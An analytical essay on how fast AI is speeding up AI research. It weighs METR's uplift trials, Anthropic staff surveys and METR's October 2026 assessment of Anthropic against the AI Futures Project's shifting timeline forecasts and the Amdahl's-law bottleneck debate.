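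METR concluded that the tools of late 2025 probably sped programmers up, and by more than the raw data suggest. The range of 1.04 to 1.2 times is therefore best treated as a low estimate, though the trial can't show how much too low it is. METR is redesigning the experiment and looking at alternatives, such as estimating time savings from coding agents' transcripts.

### What staff say about themselves

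Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, so they avoid the problem of people who refuse to. They produce much higher numbers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff in which the geometric mean of the responses was 4x.

It isn't clear what the respondents meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward reading, that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if all its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. The post's author would radically shorten their timelines if that were true. But someone who does one frequent chore four times faster could give the same survey answer. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately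 estimated the uplift for AI research labour as a whole at 1.7 times, according to Lifland and colleagues.

By October, Anthropic staff were reporting a speedup of about 12 times from the company's most capable internal model, in informal Slack polls where they voted with emoji. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR, which saw the polls during its study of the company, considered them very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that people had put little effort into their answers and that one person's speed is different from the company's.

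The difference between personal and company speed can be large even if every answer is accurate. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent on things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a model to train, and the other half becomes 12 times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 54%, of its former time, a speedup of only 1.85. The project's speedup could not exceed 2 however fast the staff became.

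People may also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster at making charts, but may have needed only two. For this reason, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of what people produced in a survey published in May. METR described surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, and warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

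METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey that month, in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had used the survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

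The earlier survey supported a reassuring conclusion and the later ones seem to support an alarming one, but the weaknesses METR identified apply either way. Anyone who dismisses the 12-fold polls as casual guesswork should also discount a casual survey in which staff report that AI can't yet do their jobs.

### Whether a biased answer can show a trend

Lifland and colleagues use Anthropic's surveys to track changes in coding uplift, reasoning that a measurement with a consistent bias can still show a trend. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, they track (uplift − 1), which rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase, or about 3.6 doublings.

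If staff always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor b, then

reported uplift − 1 = b × (true uplift − 1)

and b cancels out when a forecaster divides the later figure by the earlier one. The doubling time is then about two months whether b is 1 or 10. If b changes between surveys, it no longer cancels.

| Change in exaggeration over the seven months | Real growth in (uplift − 1) | Doubling time |
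|---|---|---|
| None | 12-fold | 2.0 months |
| It doubles | 6-fold | 2.7 months |
| It quadruples | 3-fold | 4.4 months |
| It grows 12-fold | None | No growth |

Exaggeration would have to grow enormously to explain the whole rise, so the surveys are decent evidence that uplift increased, but much worse evidence of how fast. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the two-month figure to about 3.5 months because the later answers were based on Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually strong for its date. Daniel Kokotajlo's median is five months, partly because he defers to colleagues who think growth is slower.

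The formula also assumes a particular kind of bias. In the 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, the same figure as in Anthropic's earlier survey, but it had actually slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor of 1.5 in both surveys, their true uplift rose from 0.84 to about 2.7. That is a large increase, but because uplift started below 1, (uplift − 1) was negative at first and had no doubling time.

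There are good reasons to doubt that the bias is stable. The programmers in the trial did some tasks with AI and others without, yet they still misjudged how much it affected their speed. Someone who has used AI agents every day for a year has no such recent comparison and has to imagine working without them. People may also exaggerate more when a new model has just impressed them, or less once they have learned what it gets wrong. The best check would be for companies to time a few tasks with and without AI whenever they run a survey, but METR's experience suggests that many staff would refuse to do the tasks without AI.

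### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the company's models improve, rather than how fast people feel they are working. METR did this and published the results on its website on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

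METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use. It also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Three of them, which the company called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the study, had finished training between July and October. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received direct access to these models.

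The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the company's scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, equivalent to roughly two years of progress at the old pace each year.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other decisions in the analysis matter at least as much.

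| Basis of the estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Much of the range in the last row depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa adds that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

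The estimate for all developers may point to a problem with the baseline. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress, or that the company tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did. The acceleration is the recent rate of progress divided by the earlier rate, so understating the earlier rate inflates it. If Anthropic had been progressing 30% faster before October 2025 than its scores showed, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

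Drawing on the index and other evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because the index consists largely of tasks with checkable answers. The agents that wrote rejected research papers in July were good at that kind of work but bad at deciding which experiments to run. METR also warned that models are nearing the maximum scores on the index's benchmarks, and that index scores have sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

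### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old rate, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. The 80% figure is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff had no agreed figure.

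The case that AI caused the change rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The 1.9 is an average over the year from October 2025, while the 80% describes the end of that year. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. Multiplying the two figures would therefore credit AI with some progress that probably had other causes.

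Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described "signs of life". A doubling of the pace of research with people still in charge is therefore weaker evidence of imminent full automation than it might seem. But it shows that AI research can speed up before it is fully automated, a possibility METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking.

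METR saw no evidence of a shortage of data, computing power or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the study and was not confident in this conclusion.

### The evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

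Readers must therefore decide how far to trust METR's judgment. It took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

The conclusion is somewhat more credible because it went against what the evaluators expected. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, remarks that the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Outsiders learn more when evaluators change their minds after seeing private data than when they keep their original view. The private data could still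 have misled METR, which reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much outside estimates of AI's effect on research can depend on what a company publishes. In the public version, Anthropic described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was consistent with that, but someone who read only that wording might easily have guessed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

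METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

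### Shares of code and shares of research

Companies also publish figures on how much of their work AI does. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It separately estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

AI's share of code can be the same whether or not AI speeds up programming. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 90 of those lines and the programmer uses the time saved to check them, AI's share is 90% and there is no speedup. If the programmer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds another 900, the share is again 90%, but output is ten times larger. Similarly, compilers have produced nearly all machine code for decades, but that percentage doesn't measure how fast software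 improves.

The total amount of code is a closer measure of speedup, but it counts longer code as more output. In an essay on AI's role in its own development, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The October filing gave a third-quarter figure of over 45 times. Even if the company measured the two quarters somewhat differently, the amount of code grew far faster than the models improved by METR's estimate. Some of the added code may be tests and one-off tools that nobody would have paid a person to write.

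The 26% is more relevant to automation, because leading a piece of research involves more than typing. To convert it into a speedup, a forecaster would need to know what it is a percentage of. If it is 26% of the hours people would otherwise have spent, and supervision takes no time, people would have 74% of the work left, and the speedup would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times. The actual speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with research that people lead. It could be lower if supervision takes up much of the time saved, or if Claude mostly leads extra projects that staff would not otherwise have done.

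Anthropic based the 26% on ratings by its own models, which may be too generous, like the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The rise from under 1% in six months is probably too large for generous ratings to explain entirely, but the 26% itself is less reliable. It is also weak evidence of how important Claude's work is. Claude could lead a quarter of the research and still, as METR found, make no major independent contribution to the parts of training that matter most.

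### Models that the public sees late

METR dated each model by when most of Anthropic's employees could use it. A launch date would be misleading for a model that staff had used for months before release, and unreleased models have no launch date. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

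An AI company's staff may use a model for months before its release, so a forecaster who relies on public releases is measuring an earlier state of the field. This delay causes an error in forecasts of when a capability first exists, and the error grows as progress speeds up. If the pace of progress doubles, a model released four months after staff start using it is behind by what would have been eight months of progress at the old pace.

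A change in the delay before release can also look like a change in the speed of progress. If a company's internal models improved by one unit every month, and it lengthened the delay from two months to five over a year, the public would see nine units of progress that year instead of twelve and might conclude that AI progress had slowed by a quarter. If the company then cut the delay back to two months over the following year, the public would see fifteen units, although the internal models were still improving by one unit a month.

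Outsiders can't fully correct for this by adding a few months to every estimate, because companies may also run their own models with far more computing power than the public uses. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put it at roughly 10,000 times as much, though that figure is loose. A company running a model at that scale may get results that ordinary users won't see even after release.

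## How forecasters turn results into dates

To get a date from a time horizon or an uplift figure, a forecaster has to decide how high it must rise and how fast it is rising. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, has published its choices on both and revised them four times in a year. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

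The group forecasts two main milestones. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when such a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Revision | Main reason for the change | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
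| December 2025 | A rebuilt model | Automated Coder in 2030 | Automated Coder in mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | New methods based on uplift and revenue | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | METR's study of Anthropic | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

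The rows aren't perfectly comparable. The last one concerns a later milestone, and the forecasters did not all explicitly assume until August that development goes as fast as technically feasible. The forecasts also shifted slightly between the first two rows. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the original 2025 forecast, records medians of late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland in January 2026.

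### December 2025: a new model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from METR's 80% time horizon. A forecaster extends the trend, guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and finds the date when the trend reaches that length. The model then adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI speeding up AI research, and for each doubling of the horizon being easier than the last. It includes the last adjustment because an AI that beats people on tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. Repeating the calculation with many combinations of parameters produces a spread of dates.

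With Lifland's median parameters, the group's earlier model had put the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031. The group broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years later |
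| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments treated as a limit on research | 1 year later |

Only about 0.6 years of the change in the forecast came from observing that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old parameters implied. Much of the rest came from correcting mistakes. The old model had assumed that research never gets harder as a field advances, and a bug had overstated the speed-up from AI systems well short of the milestone. The forecasters had mainly changed how they modeled AI progress, though someone who saw only the two dates might have concluded that progress had stalled in 2025.

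Kokotajlo also listed evidence that would change his forecast. He thought growth in time horizons would more likely than not slow within a year or two, so if it continued at the current pace or faster, he would expect the milestones sooner. He would also expect them sooner if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled. The evidence he most wanted was a reliable trend in coding uplift, and he expected to rethink the model around it if one became available.

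### April 2026: a faster trend and an impressive model

By April, growth in time horizons had not slowed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) adopted METR's revised task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

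A simple calculation separates the effects of his two changes. METR estimates that Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes. At about 2,000 hours per working year, that horizon must double about 12.3 times to reach three working years, or 10.7 times to reach one.

| Horizon required | Wait if it doubles every 5.5 months | Wait if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 68 months | 49 months |
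| One year | 59 months | 43 months |

The two changes together shorten the wait by 25 months, about 19 from the faster doubling time and six from the lower requirement. Growth speeds up over time in the full model, so Kokotajlo's actual median moved by only about a year and a half, and to an earlier date than this table gives. But the proportions suggest the impression mattered less than the measured trend, and Lifland's median moved by a similar amount without that impression.

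An impression can be legitimate evidence for this parameter, because nobody has seen an Automated Coder and so no measurement can show what horizon one would have. Forecasters have to judge how useful a system with a given horizon is in practice, and watching Opus 4.6 work is relevant to that. If a model with a horizon of barely an hour already does a large part of a programmer's job, a one-year horizon may be enough to do all of it. There was also some evidence beyond Kokotajlo's own reaction, since Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

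Kokotajlo may have counted Opus 4.6 twice, because its test results had already helped to shorten the doubling time. If the model impressed him only because it was further along the trend than expected, the faster trend already accounted for that, and he should have kept the requirement at three years. He should have lowered it only if the model was more useful than its horizon would suggest. A reader's comment under *METR Time Horizons* gives some support for this second explanation. The reader pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, the measure Kokotajlo's requirement uses, lay on the existing line through o3 and GPT-5.2, so an unexpectedly long horizon would not explain why the model impressed him.

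He also didn't say in his December list what kind of experience would raise or lower the requirement, so it is hard to know whether a disappointing model would have pushed it up to nine years. He could have guarded against this by writing down what he expected a model with a one-hour horizon to do in a week of real programming and comparing Opus 4.6 with that. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial felt faster while working more slowly, which is a good reason not to rely on an unrecorded impression.

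Still, the impression changed his estimate of the required horizon by only 1.6 doublings, which was small compared with his uncertainty. In December he had wondered whether a one-month horizon might be enough or whether the requirement might be 100 years. Those are about ten doublings apart, or 41 months at the faster rate.

### August 2026: extrapolating uplift

That uncertainty about the requirement was a main reason for the August revision. Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. One extrapolates AI company revenue growth, and the other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding uplift. It is easier to say what level of uplift would amount to automation than what time horizon would.

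Their simplest version has three parameters: present uplift, uplift at the milestone, and the time it takes for (uplift − 1) to double. The wait is then

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a milestone uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

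The present uplift was a compromise between widely differing estimates. Kokotajlo treated the 1.04 from METR's second trial as roughly a lower bound, and also considered Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 and the 4 from Anthropic's staff survey. The next table keeps the milestone at 20 and varies the other two parameters. The 3.5-month column is the group's adjusted reading of Anthropic's surveys, and the seven-month column is an invented slower case.

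| Present uplift | Wait if doubling takes 3.5 months | Wait if it takes 5 months | Wait if it takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 months | 44 months | 62 months |
| 1.2 | 23 months | 33 months | 46 months |
| 1.7 | 17 months | 24 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |

An error in the doubling time changes the wait more than a proportionally equal error in (uplift − 1). Halving the doubling time from five months to two and a half would shorten the wait by almost 11 months, while doubling (uplift − 1) would shorten it by five. But present uplift is so poorly measured that it currently makes the bigger difference. Moving from the lowest uplift estimate to the highest in the middle column changes the wait by 31 months, while moving from the fastest doubling time to the slowest in Kokotajlo's row changes it by 15.

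If a good trial established that present uplift was between 1.7 and 2.5, the remaining uncertainty about it would change the forecast date by less than six months, and the doubling time would become the more important thing to measure. The milestone figure matters much less. Using the full AI Futures Model's figure of 32 instead of 20 would make the date only three and a half months later.

The full model also produces earlier dates than the simple formula, because its doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more coding tasks. Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027. In charts that Lifland and colleagues published, he gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070, so the two differed far more about slow outcomes than fast ones.

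Kokotajlo took some confidence from the similar dates given by time horizons, uplift and revenue. However, the three estimates are not independent, because the same people chose the parameters for all of them and the rest of the model is shared. Lifland also looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift parameters. The group acknowledged that it might have leaned towards confirming its existing views.

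### November 2026: a surprise

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their figure is consistent with dividing the current pace, 2 times the earlier one, by the pace without AI's contribution, 1.2 times the earlier one. The speed-up applies to overall progress, which also depends on computing power, so it is a much larger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive.

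Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at under 4%. All the forecasters then said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. Kokotajlo had previously given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

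The group used several methods, with the following results.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
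| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads or does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, and some depend on its employees' impressions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate sources would be.

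The method in the first row applies Bayes' rule to a simulation. If a model produces 1,000 possible futures and fewer than 40 show a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, the forecaster keeps only those and checks when the milestone arrives in them. This is sound if the model is basically right. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the dates became later, because the two requirements together implied slower growth than in most of the runs that had reached 1.7 by November.

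But an outcome with a 4% probability is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% confident in the model and thought a speed-up this large had a 20% chance of happening if the model was wrong. The probability that the model is right would fall from 80% to 44%, since 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.04) ≈ 0.44, where 0.032 is 0.8 × 0.04 and 0.04 is 0.2 × 0.2. If the model is wrong, the surviving runs may match the present for the wrong reasons and be poor guides to what follows. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

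METR's estimate could also be off. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3, which would mean a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2 if AI's share is still 80%. According to Infobae, METR is also cautious because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a forecaster gives a 4% chance that the true speed-up is 1.7 and a 96% chance that it is 1.2, and METR's findings are five times as likely if it is 1.7, the findings raise the 4% to only 17%.

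A forecaster who accepts 1.7 as the true figure must therefore trust METR's estimate much more than the model's earlier output. It would be odd to then rely on the same model for the February 2027 date. The group's looser conclusion, that the milestone will probably arrive sometime in 2027, depends less on any one method, but it is still a large step to take from a measurement with such a wide range.

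The December revision corrected real errors, but the surprise also suggests that it may have gone too far. The biggest reason for the later dates was a smaller estimated speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated, and METR's findings suggest that this speed-up is already large. Both Lifland and Kokotajlo had also moved their dates later as a precaution, partly because the model might contain unknown mistakes, but the mistake that appeared in November was in the other direction. Unknown errors are a better reason to widen a forecast in both directions than to move it later.

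Other forecasters had also underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz found the group's change of direction reasonable but overdue, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. METR's outside confirmation had some value because a company has reasons to exaggerate its progress, but METR was working largely from Anthropic's own data. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

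### Amdahl's law and the dispute over bottlenecks

Forecasters who go from METR's finding to a Superhuman AI Researcher have to assume that the recent progress will extend to parts of research that a computer can't easily score. Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues doubt that it will. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they expect fast progress on narrow, checkable work, such as making AI systems run more efficiently, but don't think it will lead to explosive progress in all areas. Their main evidence that open-ended research is still a bottleneck is their shadow evaluations, in which agents did the engineering and then wrote papers that experts rejected.

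Their argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]

If AI speeds up half of a job by a factor of 100, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of its former time, which makes it about 1.98 times as fast. The overall speed-up therefore depends more on how much of the work AI can speed up than on how fast it does that part.

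| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times faster | Overall gain if it is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50.3 times |

The AI Futures Project doesn't dispute the law. In its December model, experiments already limited progress, so faster coding alone brings diminishing gains. In a quarter of its simulations, Halstead's August forecast set a minimum of six months between an Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at almost everything. This allows for research steps that nobody has thought of and that can't run in parallel. The disagreement is about whether the fraction f will keep rising towards 100%, and especially whether AI will acquire research taste.

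The evidence on research taste is limited and mixed. Lifland and colleagues mention preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on verifiable tasks. Because of that group's work, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 (in the model's own units). In the shadow evaluations, where the agents had no program to check whether an idea was good, they failed mainly because of poor judgment. Both results are consistent with the view that taste is improving quickly only on verifiable tasks.

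Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but people can change it. When code takes little time to write, a researcher can test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used Anthropic's code output to examine how rigid the mix is. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could do only twice as much of the other work, and so could use only twice as much code. Anthropic's code output per person had risen eightfold, more than the twofold rise that fixed proportions would allow.

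From this increase, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code was as good and concise as the old. That condition is doubtful. Anthropic itself thought the eightfold figure overstated the productivity gain, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with him. If much of the extra code is padding or serves projects of little value, a strict bottleneck could still exist. Still, the calculation shows that a forecaster can't assume an eightfold rise in useful code, an even split between coding and other work, and a fixed mix of the two all at once.

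The most direct reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months. How much weight a forecaster should give this depends on how likely METR was to notice such a bottleneck if one existed. If a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that there is one, and METR had a 50% chance of detecting it, the fact that METR found nothing lowers that probability to 33%. If METR had a 20% chance of detecting it, the probability falls only to 44%.

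Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to expect the lower chance of detection, which is that a bottleneck may stay hidden until another one is removed. They point out that few people recognised the importance of energy supplies for data centres until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. METR itself was not confident in its conclusion.

METR's central finding, a doubling of the pace on well-specified tasks, also does little to settle the dispute. The AI Futures Project would expect this on the way to a Superhuman AI Researcher, and Kapoor and colleagues also expected quick progress on such tasks. The finding is stronger evidence against the view that AI could not yet speed up AI research much.

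### What would count against each view

The AI Futures Project has made predictions that could soon prove wrong. In half of its model's filtered runs, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by February 2027. If a study in spring 2027 found that AI was still speeding up progress by only about 1.7 times, those runs would look badly wrong, though the group's broader forecast for 2027 could still be right. According to Kokotajlo's December list, slower benchmark trends or weak revenue growth would also count against that forecast.

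The forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows development, which could make it hard to tell whether it has failed. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea. If the companies slow down slightly and 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecasters could blame the slowdown. They could prevent this by saying now how large a slowdown would have to be to void the forecast, perhaps as a percentage cut in the computing power that companies use for training and experiments.

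Forecasters can also check benchmark trends against AI performance on companies' own tasks. Redwood Research had estimated that time horizons at 50% success were only two or three times longer on METR's tasks than on randomly chosen internal company tasks, and didn't think the gap was growing rapidly. With a four-month doubling time, that gap delays a forecast by four to six months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates a 33-fold gap for OpenAI at 80% success. If that gap persists through 2027, dates based on benchmark trends will have been much too early.

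Kapoor and colleagues say they need to find out how far AI can progress through improvement on checkable tasks alone, and how quickly better training and scaffolds can overcome agents' poor judgment. They don't give a date or a score that would change their minds. If experts accepted agents' papers across 20 new shadow evaluations, that would be strong evidence that the judgment problem was temporary. Continued rejections would support their view of the agents, but not necessarily their view of the pace of progress, because they concede that open-ended research may not be essential to AI improving itself. If models keep improving faster and faster across many kinds of work while experts still reject agents' papers, the weakness Kapoor and colleagues found will be real, but it won't have held back AI progress.

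## How past forecasts fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AI will match the best human researchers in 2027 or 2050, but many shorter-term predictions, such as a test score at the end of a given year, can now be checked. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of such predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but also underestimated it. AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

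Todd's conclusion fits forecasts of test scores well. Forecasts of useful work and economic effects have a more mixed record.

### Test scores

Many of the forecasts in Todd's review come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

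| Measure | Todd's forecast | LEAP medians | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | Experts 75% and public 50% by 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 | Experts 14% in 2026 | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by spring 2026 |

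The forecasts were most clearly wrong on FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast that AI would score 90% or more by 2030, and AI passed 90% about four years before then.

The programming result is less precise than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would solve five or more. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems, too many to plausibly explain by luck.

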